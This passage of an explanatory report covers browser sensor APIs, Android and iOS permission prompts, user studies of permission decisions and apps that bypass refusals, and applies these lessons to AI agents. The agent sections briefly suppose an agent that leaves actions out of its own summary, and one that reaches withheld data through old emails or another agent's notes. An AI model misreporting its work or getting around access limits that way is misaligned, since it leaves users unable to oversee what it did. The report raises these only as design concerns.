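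Some browser makers withdrew access altogether, and the API now ships only in Chromium. W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews the design of web features, discussed the API's future in *Devices and Sensors Working Group 2026 Charter* (2026). TAG asked whether a site needs to know the charge at all, or whether the browser could check the battery and send the site a simple "please reduce power use" signal. Kostiainen replied that the working group had written a proposal for a higher-level battery signal.

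Olejnik pointed out that rooms differ in brightness, so light readings from a phone carried around its owner's home might reveal the number of rooms and perhaps something about the owner's wealth, though he called this scenario possibly far-fetched. Two devices that record the same changes in light are probably in the same room, which lets a tracker link them to one person. Other researchers had shown that detailed readings could identify the video someone was watching. Olejnik again recommended a few broad levels, such as "dim", "normal" and "washed", instead of the planned scale of 0 to 10,000 lux.

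The W3C group revised its ambient light standard after a paper by Olejnik. According to a comment on Mozilla's bug tracker, the changes included a limit on how often pages can poll the sensor, and Olejnik reviewed the result. Even so, according to W3C's proposed charter, Chromium has only a prototype of the API, and no browser engine ships it by default.

Olejnik's report also shows why judging each feature alone is risky. The Vibration API only makes the phone buzz and gives a page no data. But a page that can also read the accelerometer can measure how that particular sensor responds to the buzz, which helps the page fingerprint the phone.

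### Asking the user and limiting every page

Browser makers can respond to a leak by asking each user for permission before a page gets the data, or by reducing what any page can get. The two approaches would have had different effects on the known leaks.

| Leak | If browsers had asked the user | If browsers had limited every page |
|---|---|---|
| PIN inference from a hidden tab | Stopped only if the user refused that site | Stopped by the visibility check |
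| PIN inference from another site's frame | Stopped only if the user refused | Stopped by the default permissions policy, or by the focus test if the page made an exception |
| Card details typed into a payment frame, read by the page around it | Probably not stopped, since a player may well let a game read motion | Stopped by the focus test, which the older standard lacks |
| Fingerprinting by a page in view | Stopped if the request looked odd and the user refused | Made harder by coarser values |
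| Fingerprinting by an advertising script inside a trusted page | Not stopped once the user had allowed the site | Made harder by coarser values |
| Battery charge used as a short-term identifier | Stopped only if the user refused | Mostly stopped by a few broad levels, and fully by removal |
| Light readings that reveal a video or a shared room | Stopped only if the user refused | Made harder by broad levels and slow polling, and stopped by not offering the sensor |

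Limits work well here partly because the most damaging attacks rely on access that honest pages rarely need. Hardly any site has a good reason to measure how a phone moves while its owner types into another company's form, so browser makers can forbid this for every site. Fingerprinting is harder to limit because sensor readings coarse enough to prevent it might also spoil a racing game. A permission prompt would still help against fingerprinting when a page's request looked odd.

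Olejnik proposed that W3C grade features by sensitivity, so that browsers could reduce the number of prompts by allowing the least sensitive features without asking. This is safest for features whose data is already coarse. For example, a signal that contains only a request to reduce power use doesn't need a prompt.

People who build tools for AI agents can make the same choice. A calendar tool could return the hours when someone is free and leave out the names of their appointments. An agent arranging a meeting would then have no medical appointment to disclose, whether or not anyone was monitoring it.

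Limits on sensor access hinder honest developers as well as dishonest ones. In the 2012 discussion that Adamski began, Doug Turner of Mozilla objected that a good navigation app would want acceleration data in the background to follow each turn. Sicking suggested a compromise: apps that already had access to GPS would receive orientation and rotation readings at a rate too slow to detect keystrokes. The user's earlier decision about location would determine which apps got the data, and the lower rate would limit the damage if the user had trusted the wrong app. The standards contain no such exception. W3C's list of open issues for the Generic Sensor API includes a request from May 2018 to let step counters run in the background.

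## Android's move from install-time lists to first-use prompts

Blanket limits like those browsers place on motion sensors are harder to apply to phone apps, since many people want a weather app to know where they are or a messaging app to read their contacts. In early versions of Android, Google left the decision to users, who made it once, before installing an app.

*Android Permissions*, a 2012 paper by Felt, Ha and colleagues, described how install-time lists worked. Android defined 134 permissions, and developers listed the ones an app needed in a file packaged with it. When a user pressed "Download" in Google's app store, a final page showed these permissions under broad headings such as "Your personal information". The user had to accept all of them or abandon the installation. Android didn't show the list again after that unless the user looked for it in the settings.

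Android asked for permissions only once, at install, because Google's documentation warned that users who see too many prompts start "saying 'OK' to any dialog that is shown". One list per app would keep interruptions rare, but it could protect only the people who read it.

### Who read the list

In September 2011, Felt and colleagues advertised a survey inside Android apps and offered a free song for completing it. Of the 308 respondents, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app.

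People tend to exaggerate their caution in surveys, so the researchers also watched people install apps. They recruited 25 Android users for what looked like a study of how people choose apps, met them in a coffee shop and asked them to use their own phones to find a coupon app. After each participant passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

Four of 24 participants (17%) had looked at the permissions. This count excludes one person who had never installed an app without help. Another ten hadn't looked but knew that the page listed permissions, and the remaining ten didn't know the list existed. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 37%, but the larger survey found a similar share, which makes about one in six believable.

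Three of the ten who knew about the list said they had stopped reading it. About 90% of apps requested at least one permission, so users saw a list on nearly every installation, whether or not the app was risky. One woman's worry about location requests faded after she had seen so many of them. These few recollections don't measure habituation, but they suggest that asking once per app was frequent enough to cause it.

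### What readers understood

The survey also tested comprehension by showing each respondent three of eleven questions. Each question showed a permission as it appeared on the installation page and offered four possible meanings. Of the 302 people who answered all three, eight (2.6%) got them all right.

That figure, which the paper rounds to 3%, partly reflects strict marking. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right choice and no wrong ones. Of the individual answers, 21% met that standard, while 53% included at least one right choice. If everyone had a 21% chance of answering each question correctly, fewer than 1% of people would get three out of three.

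Some respondents may also have misread the format. Of the 54 people who saw one question about permission to read text messages, 30 ticked "messages you've sent" and 25 ticked "messages you've received", but nobody ticked exactly those two. Many people seem more likely to have picked a single answer than to have thought an app could read only sent or only received messages.

Other mistakes are harder to excuse this way. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents correctly said that it let an app place calls, and 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.

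In the interviews, participants explained the permissions of an app they had recently used and got 39% right on average. The researchers then asked whether that app could send text messages without the user's knowledge. Only nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Eleven wrongly believed their app could, including a man with some experience of writing Android apps. Because the list showed only what an app could do, users had to know which permissions were missing to work out what it couldn't do.

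Fifty-seven percent of the survey respondents claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions, but only five of the 25 interviewees could describe a case in detail. Two of those five understood very few of the permissions on their own phones. Only two interviewees had noticed permissions, understood them reasonably well and acted on them.

Felt and colleagues thought that a few experts might still protect everyone else by complaining in reviews, since six interviewees had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. They advised against letting users accept or refuse each permission separately until people understood permissions better, but Android later allowed this anyway.

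### A week of requests from 36 phones

An installation page can't show the user how often or when an app will use a permission. To find out, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, modified Android to record every request apps made for a protected resource. Thirty-six people used the modified phones as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day.

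Only 12.0% of the requests came from an app the person was using at the time. Another 12.9% came from background services the person could probably notice, such as music players. The other 75.1% were invisible: 60.0% came while the screen was off, 14.4% from services that gave no sign of running, and 0.7% from apps the person had switched away from. In one case, Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location, while its owner played Solitaire.

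Most of these requests were routine. The most common invisible request, at about 31,000 per person per day, only checked the phone's network connection, and Facebook's app sometimes made that check almost five times a second. Location requests were more worrying. Android showed an icon when an app used GPS, but apps mostly inferred location from mobile phone masts and Wi-Fi networks, so the icon appeared for 0.04% of location requests.

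The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 permissions that Felt, Egelman and colleagues had judged suitable for prompts during use (*How to Ask for Permission*). At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what the app had accessed, and said whether they would have blocked it. They would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one.

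Participants thought the data was irrelevant to what the app did in 79 of the 149 blocked requests. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said. They considered the data too private in 49 of the 149. Participants may have been wrong about what an app needed, and might have allowed more requests if the developer had explained them.

Participants would also have blocked a larger share of requests from invisible apps (43%) than from visible ones (29%). They would have blocked about half of a separate set of 250 requests made while the screen was off, though the difference between that set and the requests shown with screenshots was not statistically significant.

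The 35% applies only to the requests in the screenshots. The researchers chose these requests to cover a wide range of apps and permissions, not to represent all traffic, so multiplying 35% by 27 million would not give the number of unwanted requests.

### What it would cost to ask every time

If people object to a third of the requests they see, Android could prompt them whenever an app is about to read something sensitive. Wijesekera and colleagues counted how many prompts this would produce for four kinds of action. The table gives the daily average per person.

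| Action | App visible | App invisible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the phone's location | 758 | 3,881 | 4,639 |
| Reading stored text messages | 378 | 72 | 450 |
| Sending a text message | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Reading browser history | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| All four | 1,155 | 3,956 | 5,111 |

These are the requests that exposed data or sent a message. Android checked the relevant permissions 11,598 times a day, but more than half of those checks gave the app nothing sensitive. An app might only have asked whether Wi-Fi was on, for example.

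The paper reports 213 requests an hour for these permissions, which matches the smaller count (5,111 ÷ 24 ≈ 213). Prompting for each request would mean one prompt about every 17 seconds, day and night. Prompting at every permission check would mean 483 prompts an hour, or one about every seven seconds.

Answering 5,111 prompts a day at two seconds each would take almost three hours. The prompts would also arrive in bursts. The researchers cite an earlier finding that phone screens are off 94% of the time, which leaves about 86 minutes of use a day. If that held for these participants, the visible apps alone would have produced a prompt every four or five seconds while the phone was in use. Many of the other prompts would have appeared when nobody was looking at the phone.

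Location accounts for 91% of the total, so asking every time would make it unusable. Asking every time is workable for some rare actions, though. A prompt before every text message would have interrupted people only eight times a day, and messages can cost money or embarrass the sender.

In 2015, Android 6.0 adopted the first-use prompt, a compromise that Apple's iOS already used. The user sees a dialog the first time an app requests a type of data, and the system applies the answer to all of that app's later requests for that type until the user changes the setting.

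Asking only on first use greatly reduces the number of prompts. In the 2015 logs, even a stricter version that asked separately about visible and invisible use would have shown people an average of 29 prompts during the week while they were using their phones. Asking every time would have produced almost 36,000.

### How well the first answer predicts later ones

First-use prompts save effort on the assumption that people will want the same thing next time. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption on 131 people in early 2016 in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*. The participants' phones still used install-time approval. About once a day, the phone asked participants whether they would have allowed a recent sensitive request. They knew their answers would not affect the app.

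The researchers collected 4,224 answers, 60% of which were refusals. They calculated how often different permission systems would have made the choice the person wanted. Install-time approval would have done so 25% of the time, and first-use prompts 84.6%.

The 25% and the 60% can both be right because they are different kinds of average. Install-time approval allows everything, so it is right whenever the person would have allowed the request, which was 40% of the time across all the answers. The 25% is the median participant's score. Suppose that five people answer 20 prompts each and would allow 0, 1, 5, 15 and 19 of them. Together they allow 40 out of 100, but the person in the middle allows five out of 20, or 25%. The 60% therefore doesn't imply the 25%, though Wijesekera and colleagues write as though it did.

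The first-use figure is also a median, but it covers fewer answers. The researchers compared each person's first answer about a particular app and permission with that person's later answers about the same pair, so requests that came up only once couldn't count. A high refusal rate doesn't lower this score, because a first-use system can apply a refusal to later requests. If someone refuses everything, a first-use system is right every time after the first answer, while install-time approval is always wrong.

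The researchers divided participants into "Defaulters", who refused less than 10% or more than 90% of requests, and "Contextuals", who fell in between. Defaulters made up 53% of participants. The next table shows the median accuracy for each group under several rules for when to ask.

| When the phone asks | Average prompts per person | Contextuals | Defaulters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never during use (install-time approval) | 0 | 44.1% | 6.0% | 25.0% |
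| Once for visible apps and once for invisible apps | 2.0 | 52.3% | 95.3% | 81.5% |
| Once for each permission | 3.8 | 58.0% | 95.5% | 82.1% |
| Once for each app and permission (Android 6.0's rule) | 12.3 | 64.5% | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| Once for each app, permission and visibility | 15.8 | 64.3% | 92.9% | 83.3% |

Two prompts do almost as well as twelve for the median person because one or two answers are enough to identify somebody who always says no. For Contextuals, the people who were thinking about each request, Android's rule raised accuracy from 44.1% to 64.5%, a useful gain but far smaller than the jump from 25% to 84.6%. Their first answer was wrong roughly a third of the time.

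Wijesekera and colleagues also built a classifier to predict whether a person would allow a request. It uses the type of data, whether the requesting app is visible, the time of day and how often the person has refused similar requests, including those made while the same app was on the screen. When confidence in a prediction is low, the system can prompt the user.

The paper's introduction gives an accuracy of about 95% for this approach. In a later test, the researchers trained the classifier on other people's answers and up to 12 first-use answers from the person whose choices it would predict, and it matched 96.8% of that person's later answers. A simpler test, which split everyone's answers at random into training and test sets, gave 92.2%. These figures all measure agreement with what people said they wanted, so they can't show whether people had judged the risks correctly.

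Even a small error rate produces many wrong decisions at this volume. The phones logged a sensitive request about every six seconds, or 14,400 a day. If the sampled requests were typical, a first-use system would make about 2,200 wrong decisions per person per day, and a classifier with 96.8% accuracy would make about 460. Some of those errors would block data the user was happy to share, and the rest would release data the user wanted to keep private.

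### When refusing has consequences

Participants in the 2017 study lost no features by refusing a request, because the app got the data anyway. Outside the study, refusing may break a feature that the user wants. Wijesekera and colleagues acknowledged that people might refuse less often if their refusals took effect.

*Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues, 2018) describes a test with 37 people whose phones enforced their answers to permission requests for a week. Participants refused only 24% of requests. First-use prompts matched their wishes 80% of the time, and a classifier running on the phone matched them 95% of the time.

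This makes the older system look much less bad. If people refuse 24% of requests, approving everything is right 76% of the time, only slightly less than the 80% for first-use prompts. The comparison is rough because the 2018 study covered more kinds of data and a different group of people. More than half of the questions in the 2017 study concerned Wi-Fi information, which may have seemed an odd thing for an app to request. Still, much of first-use prompts' large advantage in 2017 probably came from people who refused everything because they lost nothing by refusing.

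Even in 2018, refusing a permission caused participants less trouble than usual, because the researchers had designed their system to keep apps working by giving them fake data. An app that a participant had barred from the microphone received a recording of whale song.

Studies of ordinary phones found still fewer refusals. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks as they answered real prompts on Android 6.0 or later. They granted 84% of requests (this is unrelated to the 84.6% accuracy figure). Refusal rates ranged from 10% for the calendar to 23% for the microphone.

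Some evidence suggests that people were still reading the prompts. Bonné and colleagues asked participants for their reasons immediately after each decision, and a common one was whether the app ought to need the data. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded about 36,000 decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and territories. People were more than twice as likely to refuse an unexpected request as an expected one, a difference that wouldn't appear if everyone pressed "allow" without looking.

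First-use prompts improved on the installation list because they appear while the person is using the app, which often gives a clue to what the data is for. Each prompt covers one kind of data, and a user can refuse it without giving up the app. Users also knew they could change their minds later, which Bonné and colleagues found was among the most common reasons for refusing.

People still weren't always comfortable with the permissions they approved. Participants in the six-week study said they were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they had just granted. When the researchers asked at the end how they would feel about particular apps having particular data, such as who was calling, participants were "not at all comfortable" in 29% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later questions described the data more concretely, presented the access as hypothetical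 and included apps that people had installed before the study. But the later answers suggest that people sometimes agree to a permission without picturing what it lets an app learn.

Users were more likely to agree to a request when the developer explained it. Cao and colleagues found that users refused 15.4% of requests without an explanation and 7.1% of those with one. Part of this gap could be an artefact, because some apps show their own explanation first and open Android's dialog only if the user agrees. The purposes developers state can also be incorrect, as a significant proportion were in an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps that Cao and colleagues cite.

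### Why one answer misfires

Suppose a messaging app asks for the microphone. Wijesekera and colleagues point out that this request might look strange on its own, but makes sense if the user has just tapped a button to dictate a message. If the user agrees, the first-use model treats that as agreement to every later use of the microphone by that app. The user's reason for agreeing wouldn't apply if the app turned on the microphone the next day while the phone was in the user's pocket.

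Contextual integrity explains the mistake fairly well. When somebody is following Google Maps' directions, the app acts as a navigator, and most people would expect it to know where they are. If it reads their location while they are doing something else, the recipient and the data are the same but the app's role has changed. Android 6.0, like browsers, recorded the user's answer without recording the app's role.

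An app's first request may also expose no sensitive data. For example, an app might trigger the location prompt by checking which location services the phone has, before it reads any position. The user's answer then covers later requests that do expose sensitive data. In the 2017 paper, Wijesekera and colleagues cite their earlier finding that 79% of first requests exposed no sensitive data. Their simulation left out these requests, so they regard 84.6% as an upper limit on how well Android's actual prompts would do.

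The evidence is mixed on whether adding visibility to the stored answer would improve it. In the 2015 survey, a person's first choice about an app and a permission matched a later choice only 51.3% of the time. When both requests also had the same visibility, the match rose to 83.5%. In 2017, asking separately about visible and invisible use brought no improvement, even for Contextuals, as the table above shows. The two studies measured agreement differently, and the 2015 comparison could use only cases where someone happened to be asked about the same combination twice. Visibility affected people's choices in both studies, but it was probably too crude to capture everything they cared about.

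The 2018 system let users correct its guesses. A screen listed recent requests and showed whether the phone had allowed each one. For each app and type of data, the user could choose to allow access always, only while the app was in use, or never, and the phone applied that choice before consulting the classifier.

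## Limits on background access in Android and iOS

The user's answer to a first-use prompt applies whether the app is on the screen or in the background, although Wijesekera and colleagues found that three quarters of requests were invisible to the phone's owner. Google and Apple have since added measures that treat background access differently. Each changes the question the user answers, how long permission lasts, what the user can see, or what an app can do.

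| Measure | System and year | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Location only a few times an hour for background apps | Android 8, 2017 | Capability |
| No camera, microphone or motion readings for idle background apps | Android 9, 2018 | Capability |
| Location only while the app is in use | Android 10, 2019 | Question |
| Reminders about background location | Android 10 and iOS 13, 2019 | Visibility |
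| No "always" option in the location dialog | iOS 13, 2019; Android 11, 2020 | Question |
| One-time grants, and expiry of grants to unused apps | Android 11, 2020 | Duration |
| Camera and microphone indicators | iOS 14, 2020; Android 12, 2021 | Visibility |
| Approximate location as an alternative to precise | Android 12, 2021 | Question |
| Cap on motion sampling rates | Android 12, 2021 | Capability |
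| Location button with a grant for one session | Android 17, 2026 | Duration |
| Location indicator | Android 17, 2026 | Visibility |

### A separate question for background location

Android 10 let users limit an app's location access to when they were using the app. *11 Weeks of Android* (D'Silva, Kamath and colleagues, 2020) reports that users chose this option more than half the time. With a yes-or-no prompt, those users would have had to either refuse access or grant more than they wanted.

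An app that is "in use" is not always on the screen, though the difference is slight. According to WWDC Notes, a collection of notes on Apple's developer conference, iOS counts an app as in use for a few seconds after it leaves the screen. On Android, an app can keep reading location through a foreground service, a part of the app that keeps running behind a visible notification. A navigation app can use one to give directions while the driver looks at something else.

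Both companies then made permanent access harder to obtain. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report on iOS 13's Frequent Location Tracking Reminders* (2019) explains that since iOS 13, apps have not been able to offer "always allow" in the location dialog. If an app requests permanent access and the user taps "Allow While in Use", iOS grants permanent access provisionally but reports it to the app as full permanent access. iOS shows the user a second prompt only when something happens that requires background access.

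Android 11 also requires an app to obtain permission to use location while it is on the screen before it can request background access. The second request sends the user to a settings page. Google's *Request background location* advises developers to explain why a feature needs the access and to keep the app working if the user declines. Developers also need approval from Google's app store for background location, so some requests should never reach a user.

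An experiment supports asking users separately for background access. In *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* (2017), Micinski, Votipka and colleagues showed 961 people in the United States screenshots of invented apps and asked whether they expected the app to use the microphone, location or contacts. After a tap on a clearly labelled button, 90% thought the app definitely or probably would, but only 25% expected access when nothing on the screen suggested it.

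A first-use prompt did little to prepare people for later background access. After controlling for the kind of action each person saw, the researchers found no significant difference in later expectations between people who had seen a first-use prompt and those who had seen none. A prompt when the app opened raised expectations only modestly. The participants were US crowdworkers judging slideshows, with none of their own data at risk, so the comparisons are more useful than the percentages.

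Since Android 12, users have also been able to give only an approximate location to an app that requests a precise one. Android long approximated locations using a grid of squares 2 km wide, but a square in the countryside might contain only a handful of people. According to Google, Android 17 uses larger areas where few people live.

### Grants that run out

Android 11 added "Only this time" to its dialogs for location, the camera and the microphone. The app can ask again the next time someone uses it, so users who choose this option may see more prompts. To discourage repeated requests, Android stops showing the dialog after the user taps "Deny" twice for the same permission, according to Google's notes for developers.

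Old permissions accumulate because people forget about their apps. D'Silva and colleagues reported that most users install over 60 apps and regularly use only a third of them. Android 11 withdraws an app's sensitive permissions and notifies the user if the app goes unopened for a few months. Google extended this feature to phones running Android 6 or later from December 2021, but turned it on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or newer (Google, 2021).

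The clock tracks when the app was last used, not when it last used a given permission. Someone who opens a shopping app every week may have used its camera feature only once, two years ago, and the app will still have access to the camera.

Android 17's location button is for brief tasks such as finding a nearby cash machine. When the user taps it inside an app, the app gets precise location until the session closes. Google's *Minimum Scope* requires the button for one-time uses in apps built for Android 17, and requires developers who want lasting precise access to justify it. The start date is unsettled, since *Minimum Scope* anticipates enforcement from late October 2026, while Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* dates the new policy from 27 January 2027. The second document also calls the button the "recommended" minimum.

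### Dots and reminders

On an iPhone, a green dot means an app is using the camera and an orange dot means it is using the microphone, as Gadget Hacks' *Here's Why You're Always Seeing Green & Orange Dots on Your iPhone* explains. Android shows an icon that shrinks to a dot, which the user can tap to see which app is responsible. According to Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators*, the operating system logs each access, and the part that draws the status bar monitors the log. The icon stays up for at least five seconds, or ten for location, even if an app takes only a single reading.

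Google announced that the new location indicator would appear whenever a non-system app reads the user's location. According to the technical documentation, however, the app must also be running "at a foreground state". If so, the indicator would not appear when an app reads location entirely in the background, which is when the user is least likely to notice.

Users also have to understand what an indicator means. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reports interviews with adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities about security notifications. One participant thought the orange microphone dot was a workplace availability status, another guessed that it was about Wi-Fi, and a third had no guess. Three people can't show how common such mistakes are, but the dot gives few clues to its meaning.

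After a user grants location access, reminders can show how an app has used it. iOS 13 periodically shows a map of where an app has recorded the user's location and lets the user keep allowing background access or limit access to while the app is in use. Android 10 introduced a notification that appears when an app uses location in the background. More than 75% of users who interacted with it reduced or removed the app's access.

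That figure excludes everyone who ignored the notification. If one user in ten interacted with it, for example, the changes would amount to about 8% of the people notified. Micinski and colleagues cite an earlier field study that showed people a history of how apps had used their location. The history led 95% of them to reassess whether the apps needed that access, and 58% of those restricted it further. Both results suggest that many people realized they had granted more access than they wanted when they saw what it allowed.

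### What idle apps can no longer do

Some limits apply regardless of what the user has agreed to. According to Google, Android 8 and later versions compute a new location for a background app only a few times an hour, even if the app requests updates more often. A weather app can still update its forecast, but it gets a much sparser record of the user's movements.

Android 9 placed stricter limits on other sensors. When an app goes idle, the system gives it empty audio from the microphone, stops sending it motion sensor readings and disconnects it from the camera, as Android Authority's *Android P security* described before the release. These limits are similar to the visibility check in browsers.

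The cut-off probably broke few popular apps. Micinski and colleagues also examined 150 popular apps and found that they used the camera and microphone almost entirely in response to a related tap or on a screen devoted to that purpose. One of the few exceptions was an app that photographed anyone who entered the wrong passcode three times. Location, however, had many background uses, often for no obvious reason.

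Foreground services are exempt from the Android 9 cut-off, so a voice recorder can keep recording while the user reads email. But an app could also start such a service while nobody was using the app. Google's *Foreground services in Android 11* describes a fix that prevents a service started in the background from using the camera or microphone, and lets it use location only if the user has separately approved background location. Developers must also declare in advance that a service will use the camera or microphone.

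Apps on the screen can still read motion sensors without a prompt, but Android 12 limits how quickly. Google's *Compatibility framework changes (Android 12)* gives the limit as 200 readings a second for apps built for that version, unless they hold a special permission. The limit covers the accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer, according to *Throttle sensor sampling rates at 200Hz*, OmniROM's record of the code change. If the user switches off the microphone for the whole phone, the limit applies to every app, even those with the special permission.

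The cap's link to the microphone suggests that Google wanted to keep apps from capturing speech, since 200 readings a second are too few to capture most of the human voice. The cap does little to prevent PIN theft, which needs far fewer readings.

Apple also lets installed apps read the accelerometer without asking the user, according to Mysk. In *Accelerometer sampling rate limits for third-party iOS apps*, a developer asked Apple whether there was a supported way to exceed a limit of about 100 readings a second.

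### Data that arrives despite a refusal

A permission controls one route to a piece of data, and an app may be able to get the same data another way. Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019), in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, looked for apps that did this among 88,113 popular Android apps. They ran each version of each app for ten minutes while a program tapped and swiped at random, and recorded everything the app sent over the network. When an app sent protected data that it had no permission to read, they reverse-engineered the app to find out how it got the data.

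| Data | Apps caught sending it without permission | Apps containing the code | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone's unique identity number | 13 | 159 | Shared storage, where another app had saved it |
| The phone's network hardware address | 42 | 12,408 | An unguarded function of the operating system |
| The Wi-Fi router's address, which can reveal location | 5 | 355 | The phone's network records, or the router itself |
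| Precise location | 1 | 1 | Details stored with the user's photos |

At most 61 apps, fewer than one in a thousand, were observed bypassing permissions. The real number could be higher, because random tapping misses much of what an app can do. The third column overstates the problem, because most of those apps had permission. Of the 12,408 apps that could read the network hardware address by the unguarded route, only 748 lacked permission for the official one. A small number of apps can still affect many people. Code from the Chinese company Baidu could retrieve the saved identity number, and the 20 apps that contained this code but lacked permission to read the number had at least 700 million installations in total.

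Many of these apps had never requested the permission, so no user had refused it. The router case is the clearest evidence about refusals. Code from the advertising company OpenX first tried the official route to the router's address and used the unprotected one only after Android had denied it access. The researchers also built an app that requested the relevant permissions. When they refused, the app still got the address on Android 9, then the latest version.

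Other cases look more innocent. The app that sent precise locations was Shutterfly, a photo service. It had permission to read the user's photos, and cameras often record in a photo where it was taken. Reardon and colleagues thought Shutterfly might not have meant to collect locations. They also found 70 apps sending location data without permission, but mostly because advertising services had estimated the location from the phone's internet address. A location permission can't prevent that, since the phone reveals its internet address whenever it goes online.

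The researchers reported the flaws to Google, which paid them a bounty. Since then, Android 11 has required apps built for it to use scoped storage, which limits an app to its own files and the user's media instead of showing it everything in shared storage. That should make it much harder for one app to leave an identity number where another can find it. The 2019 counts are therefore a poor guide to how many apps get around refusals today, but they do show that a platform has to protect the data wherever it is kept.

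### An agent that runs overnight

Suppose someone asks an agent at 11 p.m. to match a month of receipts to a card statement and prepare an expense claim, then goes to bed. A phone's one-time grant wouldn't suit this task, because it ends when the user finishes with the app and the agent works after the user has left. The grant would need to end at some other point, such as when the claim is complete or at 8 a.m., whichever comes first. Android revokes permissions after an app has gone unused for months, which would be too slow on its own for an agent that could read thousands of files in a night.

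A sleeping user would miss a ten-second dot, so Apple's map is a better precedent for agents that run overnight. It shows what an app has collected and lets the user narrow the app's access on the spot. The equivalent for an agent would be a morning list of the files it read, the messages it sent and their recipients, with a way to withdraw each permission. The host should compile this list from the tool calls, since the model's own summary might omit something. Even with an accurate list, the user would learn of a sent email too late to stop it.

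Reduced background access is harder to apply to agents. Android can cut off an idle app's microphone because few apps have a good reason to record while idle, but an overnight agent is meant to work unattended. The host could instead let the agent read receipts and draft the claim, but hold payments and outgoing messages until morning. It could also limit how many records the agent reads in an hour, as Android 8 limits location updates.

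Android 11's rule for foreground services suggests a further limit. The agent could keep the kinds of access the user approved before going to bed, but could not gain new ones during the night. If it needed the user's medical folder at 3 a.m., it would have to wait. The drawback is that the user might wake to an unfinished claim.

These limits don't work if the agent can reach the same data another way. An agent with no access to the address book may find the addresses in old emails, or in a notes file that a second agent with broader access has written. The host would have to restrict those sources too.

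## When to ask, when to use a button and when not to ask

In 2012, Android listed every permission at installation, while iOS asked users about only two permissions, both through dialogs. That year, in *How to Ask for Permission*, Felt and colleagues proposed choosing a method for each permission instead of using one method for all of them, so that the platform would take up users' attention only where the consequences were severe.

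Felt and colleagues based their argument on a standard model of how people answer questions with fixed options. In this model, people who take a question seriously read it, recall what they know and decide, while others go by the most convenient cue. Felt and colleagues thought that repetition and interruption both encourage careless answers, and that people then become careless with similar-looking dialogs too.

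### Five questions for each permission

The platform's designer works through the following questions in order, and stops at the first one that settles the method.

1. Can the user easily undo the action? If so, the platform grants the permission automatically. Changing the sound settings is an example.
2. If an app abused the permission, would the result be merely annoying? If so, the platform again grants it automatically. An app that keeps vibrating the phone is a nuisance, but the user can remove it.
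3. Does the user normally start the action? If so, the platform uses what Felt and colleagues call trusted UI, a control that belongs to the platform but appears within the app. Using the control grants the permission.
4. Can the user alter the action? Trusted UI suits this case too. A user might pick two photo albums instead of sharing them all, or edit an event before an app adds it to the calendar.
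5. Must the action work without immediate approval? If not, the platform shows a dialog. If so, it has to ask at installation. An app that erases text messages after a thief takes the phone can't wait for the owner to tap a button.

An automatic grant also needs a record, so that the user can find out which app changed the wallpaper and change it back.

Felt and colleagues surveyed 3,115 smartphone users about which abuses they would consider minor, then applied the procedure to 83 permissions from several phone systems. They assigned 55% of the permissions to automatic grants, 23% to trusted UI, 16% to dialogs and 6% to installation warnings. They then reviewed the 20 most popular free iPhone apps and estimated that users would see one dialog for every four apps.

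These results suggest that a platform could interrupt people much less often, but they don't show that people would make better decisions. The percentages also count kinds of permission rather than individual requests, and some kinds produce far more requests than others.

Felt and colleagues also warned against offering two methods for the same permission. An Android app could send a text message through the system's message screen, or request permission at installation and send it directly. Developers often chose the second method even when their apps didn't need it.

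### A button whose click is the grant

Trusted UI is only useful if an app can't forge the user's click. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues built a prototype operating system with buttons, called access control gadgets, designed to prevent such forgery.

Suppose a note-taking app lets its user add photos. The app requests a camera button, and the system draws it where the app specifies on its screen. When the user clicks the button, the system sends the click to a trusted program that manages the camera. This program immediately takes one picture and gives it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't save the permission for later, when the camera is pointing at something else. For navigation or video, one click starts a session and another ends it.

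A dishonest app might try to cover the button's label, or make the button appear just as the user is about to click something else. The system therefore activates a button only if it is opaque and completely visible and has stayed in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. The system accepts clicks only from physical devices such as a mouse or touchscreen, and no app can generate input for another. An embedded advertisement can't include a working button unless the surrounding page allows it. An app can draw a fake button, but clicking it doesn't give the app any access.

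The design doesn't protect a user who is tricked into pressing a real button, as in Roesner and colleagues' example of a noughts-and-crosses game that uses location buttons as its circles. The design also doesn't control what an app does with a photo after receiving it.

To estimate the benefit, Roesner and colleagues reviewed 631 known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox and found 70 that concerned access to users' devices or data. They judged that their design would have prevented 36 of the 44 in Chrome and 25 of the 26 in Firefox. That is 61 of the 70 relevant flaws but only about a tenth of all 631, most of which were problems such as memory errors that need other defences.

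They also surveyed 186 people using screenshots of real Android apps. Most thought an app couldn't use the camera or send a text until they pressed the related button, and that it shouldn't be able to. Respondents were less strict about location. But Android let apps use all of these at any time after installation, so the buttons would have made the system work as many people already believed it did.

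### Pickers and Chrome's new buttons

File pickers already worked this way. When a website requests a file, the browser opens a window listing the user's files, and the site receives only the one the user selects. The selection both grants access and sets its scope. Roesner and colleagues extended the idea to content held by other apps, such as files in Dropbox. In their version, even the program that displayed the picker couldn't read the chosen item.

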